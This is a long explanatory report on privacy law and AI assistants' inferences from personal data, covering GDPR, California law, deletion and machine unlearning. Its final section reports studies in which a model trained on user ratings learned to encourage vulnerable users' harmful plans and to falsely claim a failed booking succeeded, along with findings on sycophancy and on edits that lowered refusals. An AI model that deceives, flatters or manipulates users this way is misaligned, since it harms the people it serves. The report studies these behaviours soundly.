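A trained model is harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A developer has to show that two things are very unlikely, given all the means that someone might reasonably use:

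- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not

The Board expects regulators to look at evidence such as a model's resistance to extraction and membership inference, but it sets no numerical threshold. A developer would struggle to call the risk insignificant for the Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on unprotected records, because it could reproduce medications from them. Carefully rewriting the records before training could bring a model much closer to the standard.

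Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued in a discussion paper a few months earlier that a language model's weights don't store personal data, although the model's outputs can contain it. If that is right, Joan has rights over the training set and over what Gemini writes about her, but not over the weights.

### Where the EU's proposed changes stand

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission wanted the definition of personal data to take account of the *SRB* ruling. According to a summary by the European Parliament, coded data would no longer be personal for a company without the means to identify the person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that EU data protection authorities thought this went further than the case law and might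 encourage companies to look for loopholes.

A leaked draft would also have limited the definition of health data to information that directly reveals someone's health, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. That would have put Neil's calendar outside the stricter rules, but the Commission left the change out of the published proposal.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it kept the existing definition of personal data. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes two new articles that bear on derived data:

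- **Article 25a** says that coded data are not personal for a third party who can't identify the people concerned. Anyone who processes data on another company's behalf stays under the GDPR, so the article wouldn't release Google's contractors.
- **Article 88bis** says that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. People would keep a right to object.

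The Council would also allow traces of sensitive data in training sets if they are incidental and the company didn't set out to collect them. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Gemini's guess about Joan may not qualify because, although Google didn't set out to identify kidney patients, its own system generated the guess.

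Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that Article 88bis would make AI companies' interests automatically prevail over those of other people, even people who have never been their customers. It adds that the promised safeguards already exist in the GDPR. KIberblick instead expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. If so, the article would change little for Google, which already relies on legitimate interests. The exception for sensitive data would matter more, because Google has the most trouble with that data under current law.

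None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can't start until Parliament settles its own, which it expects to do in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

### Inferences under California law

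If Joan lives in Sacramento instead, her personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes any inferences drawn from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects, among other things, the person's characteristics, behavior or attitudes.

The state's Attorney General said in a 2022 opinion that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it has generated internally, even those drawn from public records that the statute doesn't otherwise cover. A business can protect trade secrets, such as its algorithm, but it can't withhold the inferences simply by calling them secret.

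The reference to a profile could matter for training. The Attorney General gave the example of a business that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and creates no profile by doing so. Google might argue that Gemini guessed at Joan's illness only to answer a question about Denver, but that argument is weaker if Memory stores the guess and reuses it. Joan could also reply that the statute's general definition covers any information that relates to or describes her, whether or not it belongs to a profile.

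Since January 2025, the statute has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". California seems closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg, because its rule depends on what someone can get out of the model.

California doesn't require a company to have a legal basis before it trains on personal information, but it does require notice, and it limits the company to uses that are reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed or for compatible ones. People can restrict some uses of sensitive information, including the contents of their email, but a company may still use it to improve its service. It's debatable whether training a general model counts as improving the service Joan signed up for.

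### A right to reasonable inferences

If an inference counts as personal data, the person it describes can ask to see it, but that status doesn't require whoever made the inference to have had good grounds for it. This gap concerns Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law mostly governs what goes into an analysis and does little to control the conclusions. A person can correct a wrong date of birth, but will find it much harder to correct a prediction or an opinion, because these are hard to verify.

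They propose a right to reasonable inferences, limited to those that are high-risk: conclusions that invade privacy or damage reputations, that are hard to verify, and that feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose
3. that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

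People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

Gemini's guess about Joan might not be reliable enough, because the email could mean she is a donor rather than a patient. But Google could first argue that the right doesn't apply, since nobody is using the guess to decide whether Joan gets a loan. A training record affects Joan only if the model later repeats the guess or someone else relies on it.

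Courts have closed part of the gap since Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a person refused credit by such a system is entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data. These rulings help people who face a decision, but they don't require a company to justify an inference it uses only for training.

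Other scholars doubt that extending data protection law is the right approach. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) warns that as the definition of personal data expands to cover almost all information, the law's demands become impossible to meet. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) argues that special categories of sensitive data make little sense when software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, and that the law should focus on harm and risk. Solove's approach would regulate an inference in a training set less strictly than the same inference in an insurer's file, provided the model can't reveal it.

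### What Google relies on instead of consent

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is only one of six. Google sets out its bases for the Gemini app in its October 2026 notice. For Joan in Dublin, they work out roughly as follows:

| Use of Joan's data | Legal basis | How she can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her question | Contract | Don't connect Gmail |
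| Remembering things from past chats | Consent | Turn off Memory |
| Training on her voice recordings | Consent | Leave a separate setting off, which is the default |
| Training on her saved chats | Legitimate interests | Turn off Keep activity, which also makes Gmail unavailable in Gemini |
| Creating anonymized data from her chats | Probably legitimate interests | No Gemini setting controls this |

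Google therefore asks for Joan's consent before Gemini stores information about her diet for her benefit, but doesn't ask before using her chats about the clinic to train a model for everyone.

To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful aim, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people affected. Improving an assistant is a lawful aim. It is less clear that the training is necessary, because OpenAI forgoes much of it for connected Google apps, and a company could replace the details with invented ones before training. The result of the weighing depends largely on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB's opinion warns that telling people about the processing in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make them expect it.

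Sensitive data pose a bigger problem. A company that uses health data needs an exception from a separate list, which includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. If the clinic's email counts as health data under *OT*, Google needs an exception to train on the summary, and switching on a general activity setting doesn't seem to be explicit consent to that training.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted Meta's claim that it had a legitimate interest in the training, and did not think that stray sensitive data in the posts made the training unlawful. The ruling was preliminary and concerned posts that anyone could read, so it is a poor guide to how courts would treat training on private email. Ireland's Data Protection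 Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok.

When Google relies on legitimate interests, Joan has a right to object on grounds relating to her own situation. If she does, Google has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can object through Google's help center, and a serious illness seems a good ground. The right should also extend to the anonymized data that her settings don't control, because anonymizing a chat means processing personal data first.

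In September 2025, an American jury in *Rodriguez v. Google* awarded about $425 million to people whose app activity Google had collected after they turned off a tracking setting. The setting covered less than users thought. Google argued that it had not tied the data to their identities and said it would appeal.

### One setting for several choices

If Google relied on consent for training, the Keep activity setting would have trouble meeting the GDPR's standard. Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and people should be able to agree to one use without agreeing to another. One switch covers saved chats, training, human review and access to Gmail, so Joan can't allow only Gmail access. If she turns the setting off and later back on, Gemini regains access to the apps she had connected before.

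The Search version bundles the choices even more tightly. According to Google, connecting an app lets the company train on data from it and lets all Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Translate, access the app.

In its 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court of Justice said that users must be free to refuse processing that a service doesn't need, without giving up the service altogether. The company can offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Google could point out that Gemini still works with the "Keep activity" setting off, and that it doesn't train on temporary chats. But a Gemini that can't read email is hardly equivalent for someone who wants help with email. If temporary chats can search a connected inbox, Joan can partly avoid the problem, but she has to remember to open one each time.

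Google could offer a separate setting for training on summaries and inferences from email, as it already does for voice recordings. The voice setting is off by default, and Gemini answers spoken questions whether or not it is on.

### Advertising as a new purpose

Consent also has to cover new uses of the data. MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) recounts that Google promised in June 2017 to stop using the content of personal Gmail accounts to personalize ads, and repeated in May 2021 that it never used Gmail, Photos or Drive content for ads. When a reporter asked Google's Nick Fox whether Personal Intelligence would influence advertising, he answered "TBD", according to WrittenlyHub's *Google AI Mode Can Now Read Your Gmail, Photos, and Search History*.

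The answer came on October 16, 2026. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the two versions of Google's privacy policy. In the old one, Google said it doesn't show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. In the new one, it makes an exception for anyone who chooses to share that content with another Google service that carries personalized ads. The exception covers Search, and Ghedin takes it to include Gemini too, although Google still rules out using Gemini chats for ads and says it will communicate clearly if that changes.

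Someone who connected Gmail to Search in the spring therefore made the choice while the policy still ruled out ads, and the new wording depends on that choice. Users can undo it by disconnecting the apps, although Sood notes that data already saved in their Search history may remain.

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose without fresh consent must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, what people expected and how sensitive the data are. Choosing ads is not closely related to finding a hotel reservation. People in the EU can also stop the use of their data for direct marketing without giving a reason. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that companies may break the law if they quietly change their terms to allow new uses of data, such as AI training.

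### People who never agreed

Neither Dr. Bassett nor Neil connected an app. The GDPR exempts Joan when she keeps a family calendar, but not the company that processes it for her. Google relies on legitimate interests when it processes data about other people to answer a user's request. Its legal basis for improving models covers information from connected apps in general, including information about other people.

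That basis is hardest to defend for Neil. He gets no benefit from the answer, has no setting to change, and probably doesn't expect an AI model to train on a photo of his arm. Google asks users to upload only content they have the right to share, but Joan can't reasonably ask everyone who has ever emailed her for permission. Neil has the same right to object as she does, but to use it, he would have to know that Gemini had drawn a conclusion about him, and Google would have to find that conclusion in records from his sister's account.

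Some American wiretap laws offer people like Neil a different legal route because they require every party to a communication to consent. In 2013, people who had exchanged emails with Gmail users sued Google in California for scanning messages for advertising. Judge Lucy Koh let most of the case proceed and rejected the argument that people consent to such scanning just by emailing a Gmail address. A newer lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, alleges that Google gave Gemini access to users' Gmail, Chat and Meet communications without their consent. That case concerns features inside those apps, not training on inferences.

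The 2013 case also shows how hard it is to bring such claims for a large group. In 2014, Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because people differed in whether they had known about the scanning and so might have consented to it.

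## Whether deletion reaches inferences and trained models

Suppose Joan decides in April that she wants the clinic's email gone. By then, its contents could be in her inbox, in her saved Gemini activity, in a copy that human reviewers have read, and in the weights of a model. Google treats each of these differently:

| Where the contents are | What Joan can do | How long they can last otherwise |
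|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Delete the email | Until she deletes it |
| Saved Gemini activity | Delete every chat that used the email | 18 months by default |
| Reviewed chats | Nothing in her settings | Up to three years |
| Model weights | Nothing in her settings | Google gives no limit |

Deleting an email leaves the data derived from it in place. Google says in its privacy notice that disconnecting an app or deleting data in it doesn't remove anything from a user's Gemini activity. Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the deletion. Search works the same way, and Google adds that the saved history "can still be used for product improvement, including training generative AI models".

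An early version of Google's Personal Intelligence help page tells users who want Gemini to forget something it found in an app to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app, because either step alone leaves a copy that Gemini can use. Joan would have to find each conversation that mentioned March 18. If she has deleted the email, she should be able to keep Gmail connected once the deletion takes effect.

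She can't delete a chat that a contractor has reviewed. Google's reason is that it has already disconnected the chat from her account.

The timing of a deletion matters most for the model's weights. If Joan deletes a chat before Google builds its next training set, that set may never include her appointment. Google doesn't say in its notice whether deleting a chat removes it from existing training sets, or what happens to a model already trained on it.

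### What assistants still know after deletion

Even stored text can be hard to delete completely. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on five assistants over about 3,800 sessions in June and July. They invented two people, gave each about 83 personal details, such as a medical condition and a home address, and worked these into ordinary requests for help. In a second version, they pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this". They then deleted all the chats and memories they could, waited 48 hours, and tried to get the details back.

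The table shows how often the assistants revealed the correct detail. The last column also covers indirect prompts, such as a task that requires the detail.

| Assistant | Direct questions, after ordinary chats | Direct questions, after pasted documents | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
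| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT revealed one invented user's ulcerative colitis and drug use. The lowest figures are harder to interpret because Jarin and colleagues don't report putting the same questions to accounts that had never received the details, though they chose unusual details to rule out lucky guesses. They couldn't find Gemini's option to delete all memories, so they deleted only the chats.

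These leaks almost certainly came from stored copies, since 48 hours is too short for a company to train a new model on someone's chats and release it. Some may also have been temporary, because companies warn that deletions take time to spread through their systems.

The assistants also retained details they didn't display, and Joan can't delete an entry she doesn't know exists. When Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but left memory on, ChatGPT's memory page listed 33 of the 83 details, while the page and the researchers' questions together revealed 67. Gemini and Copilot displayed none, but direct questions revealed 30% of the details from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Claude had no such gap after ordinary chats. Asking the assistant isn't a reliable check either. Copilot said it didn't have one user's date of birth, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt.

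*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows one way that information survives deletion. A user tells Gemini that they live in Paris and later deletes the messages that mention the city. Gemini's other replies in the same chat still reveal the location, because Gemini wrote them when it had that information.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that *FORGETMENOT* lacks. They gave a small open model a secret code, had the system summarize its memory, and deleted the original record. When asked for the code, the model gave it in about two thirds of cases. Matched copies of the system that had never received the code never produced it. The summary contained the code word for word, so the result mainly shows that a model will use any remaining copy. In a harder test, the records held only separate parts of the code, and three models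 that knew the rule for joining them rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases.

### Tracing an inference to its source

To delete everything that came from Joan's email, a company has to know which items came from it. Searching for the email's words could miss a note that Joan prefers low-salt recipes. Searching by meaning doesn't help much either, since nothing about a zipped sweatshirt resembles "Neil is on dialysis".

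The alternative is a record of origins. Whenever a model writes something, the system notes every item in the context window at the time. For Joan's email, the record might look like this:

1. Gemini writes a summary with the email in view.
2. It writes the answer about Denver, and the inference about kidney disease, with the summary in view.
3. It writes a memory about low-salt food with the inference in view.

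If Joan deletes the email, the system follows these links and deletes all four derived items. Ohrimenko proposes a similar record for chat histories. Saleh and colleagues gave their system complete records of which items each summary drew on, and had it remove or rebuild the affected summaries. The model then no longer recovered any codes.

Deleted data can also remain in backups and unused parts of a database. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that when mem0, an open-source memory system, deletes a memory, it copies the text into a history table. The paper's own system encrypts each item with a key that depends on the keys of everything it came from. Destroying the key to Joan's email would make every copy of the summary, the answer, the inference and the memory unreadable.

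In one test, the attacker had every file ever stored and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own separate key, and none when the keys were linked.

The drawback is that this method deletes too much, because it treats everything the model saw as a possible source. Suppose a summary draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages. The chance that the summary survives is

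(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary that draws on 130 messages has a 27% chance (0.99^130) of losing none of its sources and so being kept. A note that draws on four has a 96% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived items when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can write new summaries from the remaining messages, but this takes more computing.

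A company could record only the sources that seem most relevant to each item, but it would miss some of the links. Even with a perfect record, deleting one source leaves facts that came from others. If Joan deletes the barbecue photo, the system would erase "Neil is on dialysis", but the calendar entry and the sweatshirt receipt would remain. With the invented numbers used earlier, the probability based on those two clues is 29%, so a model could make the same guess again on weaker evidence.

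Google would need a similar record for its training data, linking each example to the emails behind it. Like differential privacy for each user, this record conflicts with disconnecting chats from accounts. Google could keep the links in a separate file that contractors can't open, but it could still use them to connect chats to accounts.

### Removing a fact from a trained model

Google could use a record of origins to find the training examples that came from Joan's email, but not to work out which weights to change, because each example slightly adjusts a vast number of weights and later examples adjust them again.

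The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those examples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that the standard for unlearning should be a model practically indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data. But companies can't retrain a large model for every request. *FAME* (2025) cites research in which approximate methods used over 100,000 times less computation than retraining.

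*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that exact deletion is possible if the developer plans for it. The developer saves copies of the model during training and logs the order of the examples, the random choices and the learning rates. To delete an example, the developer goes back to a copy saved before the example first appeared and repeats the rest of the run without it. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was identical, bit for bit, to that of a separate run without the deleted data.

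The method can't help with a model whose developer didn't keep these records, and it saves little training when the examples to be deleted are scattered. If *k* examples fall at random points in a run, the first comes, on average, 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, and the developer has to repeat the training from there. Removing five summaries of Joan's appointment would mean repeating about five sixths of the training, and removing 99 scattered examples would mean repeating about 99%.

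Most research therefore looks for approximate methods. A simple one reverses ordinary training for the data to forget, while continuing to train on other data so that the model stays useful. It adjusts the weights to lower

loss on data to keep − λ × loss on data to forget

where λ sets how hard the method pushes the model to forget. If λ is too low, the fact remains. If it is too high, the model gets worse at everything else.

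Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven deletion methods on models that had learned facts about invented authors. They checked whether each one removed the facts, kept the model's other knowledge, avoided revealing whose data it had removed, and gave the company evidence of the deletion to show the user. No method met all four criteria. When the researchers deleted a tenth of the invented authors, only one method kept enough of the other knowledge, and the model's answers then revealed which authors had been removed. Such signs that a model has forgotten a user also suggest that it once trained on that user's data.

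Their own method improves the scores by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts that contain facts it was supposed to forget, so the company has to keep running the model that memorized the data. The method may stop strangers from learning about Joan's appointment, but it doesn't delete what the model learned about it.

Other tests suggest that approximate methods often hide facts without removing them:

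- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered forgotten facts more easily than direct questions did.
- *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that emphasizes important words in the prompt. It recovered about twice as much as drawing random answers from the model.
- *Confess What You Know* (2026) includes a test in which models should have forgotten that an invented author was part of the LGBTQ+ community. Two methods that chose the material to forget without checking what the model knew left it still giving that answer, with small changes in wording.

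Yoon and colleagues add that a little further fine-tuning, or compressing the weights to save memory, can also bring facts back. A company should therefore test for a fact in several ways. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it when asked direct, reversed or indirect questions. For Joan, that could mean asking which clinic she attends, who attends the Marlow Street clinic, and whose appointment there was moved because Dr. Bassett was away.

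Derived data creates a problem that even complete retraining wouldn't solve. If Google removes one summary of the appointment and retrains the model on four others, the model may still learn the date. Yoon and colleagues would count this as successful unlearning, because Google removed everything it set out to remove, but Joan would reasonably disagree. To satisfy her, Google would have to find and remove every rewording before retraining.

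The company would also have to coordinate the deletions. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, review research up to August 2026 and conclude that testing a model can't show that the whole system has removed a fact. A memory or saved summary that the company missed could put the fact back into an answer, and from there into the next training set. They recommend tracing all copies before deleting any, and testing again after later updates.

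### Rights to erasure

If Joan lives in Dublin, the GDPR gives her a right to erasure in some cases, such as when a company processed her data unlawfully or when she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right covers inferences that count as personal data, so where it applies, Google must delete its guess about her kidneys as well as the summary.

The reviewed chats are a harder case because they aren't linked to Joan's account. Under the GDPR, a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to collect more information just to answer a request. But if the person supplies enough information to identify the record, the right to deletion applies again. Joan could give Google the clinic's name, the date and the hour, and ask it to search the reviewed chats. Google would then need another reason to refuse.

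Whether a user can demand changes to a model depends on whether its weights contain personal data, and the EDPB and Hamburg's data protection authority disagree on that. The EDPB says that regulators can, where proportionate, order a company that developed a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the model itself. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from Britain's regulator, which says that erasure may be impossible "without retraining the model...or deleting the model altogether". Enforcement has been difficult. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that the decision was set aside after a court challenge.

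The GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, is narrower because it covers only data that a person has "provided" to a company. EU regulators read this to include records of what the person did, but not what the company inferred from those records. Joan could export her emails but could not insist on exporting Gemini's conclusions about them. She would have to use her right of access to find out what there is to delete.

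If Joan were in Sacramento, California law would let her ask a business to delete personal information it had collected "from" her. Google could argue that it generated the guess about her kidneys itself and so never collected it from her. She might then have a right to see the inference but not to have it deleted.

A 2024 California law, AB 1008, established that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians can therefore argue that their deletion right extends to trained models, but the law doesn't specify how a company should comply. A company might block the information from appearing in answers and claim that the system is no longer "capable" of outputting it. The evidence that people can often recover facts supposedly removed from a model would weaken that claim.

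California also runs a deletion platform, DROP, that lets residents send a single request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, and the state's rules require them to delete inferences as well. But a data broker is a business that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Joan is Google's own customer, so the platform doesn't cover what Gemini has inferred about her, and her right to have inferences deleted is clearer against brokers than against Google.

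### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the difficulty of unlearning by requiring companies to delete entire models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when it applied face recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the models it had developed with users' pictures, and the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of people who hadn't expressly agreed to their use.

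In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app that children as young as eight had used. The government alleged that WW had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data, along with any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with it.

Neither case concerned a language model trained on summaries, but the orders seem broad enough to cover one. Face embeddings are derived data, so Everalbum couldn't have kept its models by arguing that they were trained on numbers instead of photos. A model trained on a summary of Joan's email was likewise developed, at least in part, with the contents of that email. If that didn't count, a company could escape such an order by rewriting the data first. A company that had replaced every private detail with an invented one would have a better argument,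 though it would still have used the original records to produce the rewrites.

It would be harder to show that the company broke the law. Both orders came from settlements over alleged violations and bind only the companies involved. Google tells users that it trains on summaries and inferences, so the FTC would struggle to call that training deceptive unless it found the explanation misleading. The FTC would have a stronger case against OpenAI if OpenAI broke its promise about connected Google apps, because that promise explicitly covers derived data.

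Unlike unlearning, deleting a whole model removes every fact and skill the model gained from the data. But it is a far heavier penalty for a company whose main model serves hundreds of millions of people than it was for a photo app. A regulator might instead accept deletion of the stored summaries and a ban on using them in the next model, which would leave the current model in use until the company replaced it.

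## Whether models learn to profile users, and what could follow

Even if a company deletes every record about Joan, its model may keep a knack for profiling strangers that it learned from everyone else's.

The worry that training on inferences produces such a knack rests on several claims, any of which could be wrong:

1. A model that trains on records leading from private data to a conclusion about a person gets better at drawing such conclusions about strangers.
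2. It draws them during ordinary requests, as well as when someone asks for a profile.
3. It adjusts its answers to fit them.
4. If the developer rewards answers that please users, the model learns to exploit what it has inferred.

No published experiment has measured whether training on inferences makes a model better at profiling strangers. Researchers have tested the other claims, mostly on small models or with simulated users.

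### Whether a model keeps a picture of its user

A language model converts the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and uses them to compute the next word. A *probe* is a simple program that estimates a fact from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, for example that the user is under 13.

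In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify users' traits from the activations of a 13-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write thousands of conversations by invented users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at that point. The probes identified each of the four traits with at least 94% accuracy.

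Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this accuracy required a language model at all. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only short runs of words and letters:

| Trait | Probe on Llama 2's activations | Classifier that sees only the wording | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender (two groups) | 94% | 92% | 50% |
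| Education (three groups) | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The instructions for writing the invented users' conversations asked for the trait to be reflected in them, so the text itself revealed it. The high accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama 2 had formed an impression of its user, though Garg adds that they don't rule it out.

Editing the activations gives better evidence, because the question's wording stays the same and so can't explain a change in the answer. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction associated with a trait, then asked 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4, given only the answers, correctly matched them to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the trait. In one example, the model was asked about getting to Hawaii. It suggested both direct and connecting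 flights before the edit, but said there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

The probes were less accurate for real people. When 19 volunteers, mostly students and researchers, chatted with the model, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

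Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, mainly used real conversations and prompts written to get around safety training. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, then compressed the information behind the answers into 128 numbers that the researchers could read or edit. In Llama 3.1, editing a trait changed the model's answer about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. Editing a trait also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time.

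When Holmov and colleagues used one of these edits to make the user seem well-meaning instead of hostile, Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

Their results also support Garg's caution about invented users. Probes trained on planted cues scored an F1 of at least 0.98 on similar text, but no more than 0.43 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues measured what a model infers about its user, whether or not the inference is true. For real demographics, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma and Llama models beat guessing, but only in some of the models' later layers. Chat models seem to represent the user in a way that influences their answers, but that representation is probably much less precise than one would expect from the F1 of 0.98.

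### How answers change with the user

A model can also react to who is asking without saying so. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that leading models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and report less confidence about their own behavior, when they infer that they are talking to a particular well-known AI researcher. The effects varied by model and by researcher.

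Most of the evidence on ordinary users concerns *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering someone when they need correcting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They compared answers to the bare message with answers to the same message after various kinds of added context:

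| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long conversation about science and coding only | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Evidently, a developer can build a model that reads a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

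Other studies give some reason to doubt that models tailor their flattery to each user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the affected questions got sycophantic answers for at least three quarters of the profiles tested, and only 5.5% got them for a quarter or fewer. So on most of these questions, having a profile mattered more than what was in it. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, where a stranger's profile had only a small effect. The difference may be because they wrote each message for one person, which made anyone else's profile irrelevant.

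*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that several models agreed with users more when they had stored memory profiles, but Llama 4 Scout did not, possibly because it was poor at building profiles from conversations. Information about the user didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either.

Results on persuasion are mixed too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated either a human or GPT-4 online. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person, such as age and politics, but not clearly so without them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage in having GPT-4 tailor political messages to the reader. In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational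 AI* (2025), training a model to persuade had a far larger effect than personalizing its arguments. These experiments used survey answers and demographic details. An inbox would give a model much more information about the user, but that wouldn't necessarily make the model much more persuasive.

An assistant's choices, like hints in its replies, can reveal information stored about a user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker never sees the stored profile but infers what it contains by observing the assistant's choices and asking follow-up questions.

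### What happens when training rewards approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the thumbs up and thumbs down of simulated users. Their main model was a small version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. They repeated a simple loop:

1. The model answers users who want help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question.
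2. Another language model plays the users and rates the answers.
3. Training makes the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to take drugs if they rated such encouragement highly, and telling others that a failed booking had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still identified these users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

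Some invented ratings show why this behavior depends on reading people well. Suppose sensible advice earns 0.8 on average from most users but 0.3 from a vulnerable one, while harmful encouragement earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from a vulnerable one. If *q* is the probability that a given user is vulnerable, encouragement earns more when

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 0.54. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model can't tell them apart, *q* is 0.02 for everybody and sensible advice always wins. Once the model can pick out users for whom *q* is above 0.54, it earns more by treating them differently. The same reward that is fairly safe for a poor judge of character becomes dangerous for a good one, and this is how training on inferences could do harm even if nobody intended it.

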